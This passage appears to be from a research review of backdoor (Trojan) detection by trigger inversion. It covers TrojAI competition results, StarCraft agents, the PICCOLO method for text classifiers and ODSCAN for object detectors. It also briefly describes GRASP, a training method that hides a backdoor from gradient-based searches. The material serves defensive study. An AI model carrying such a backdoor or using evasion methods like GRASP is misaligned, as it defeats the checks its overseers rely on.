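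The main advantage of searching for the trigger is that others can check the result. If the search finds a sequence of movements that makes a humanoid fall, anyone with the simulator can replay it without trusting the detector. A classifier gives the buyer only a score, such as 0.97. But the replay doesn't show whether the Trojan was implanted or arose naturally, and an agent may still have a backdoor even if the search finds nothing.

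The recovered trigger also usually differs from the real one. Chen, Guo and colleagues retrained backdoored StarCraft agents to resist the recovered patches, but the agents won only 6.7% of their games when the real trigger was present. The win rate rose to 90.7% when the researchers also reset the network units that the recovered patches activated most strongly. A recovered trigger can therefore help a defender find the backdoor, but blocking only that exact pattern would leave the agent vulnerable.

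### TrojAI's judgement

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as models grew. Weight analysis achieved near-perfect scores on LavaWorld, but those agents are small and come with a reference set, the conditions that suit it best.

The evidence for trigger inversion comes from other kinds of model. PICCOLO, a method for text classifiers, reached a ROC-AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 models and came first in two rounds. In an object-detection round, teams had ten minutes to check each model, but several existing search methods took 50 hours on average. ODSCAN reduced this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising boxes in an image. Knowing how triggers work in a particular domain therefore helped greatly to make the search practical.

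Adversarial patches are a problem for ODSCAN too. A patch can work on more than half the images given to a clean object detector, while the triggers ODSCAN recovers from backdoored detectors often work only 50% to 70% of the time, so ODSCAN needs a further test to distinguish the two. Attackers can also make the search harder. Reese and colleagues describe GRASP, a way of training image classifiers that hides a backdoor from gradient-based searches without weakening it.

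TrojAI provides no comparable evidence for agents. The trigger inversion chapter of its final report includes results on the two LavaWorld rounds, but these come from SRI's Jacobian classifier, which does not search for a trigger. The tests of PolicyCleanse, BIRD and Plan2Cleanse all used other agents. Running a search method on the public LavaWorld agents would allow a direct comparison, and would take little compute because these agents are small.
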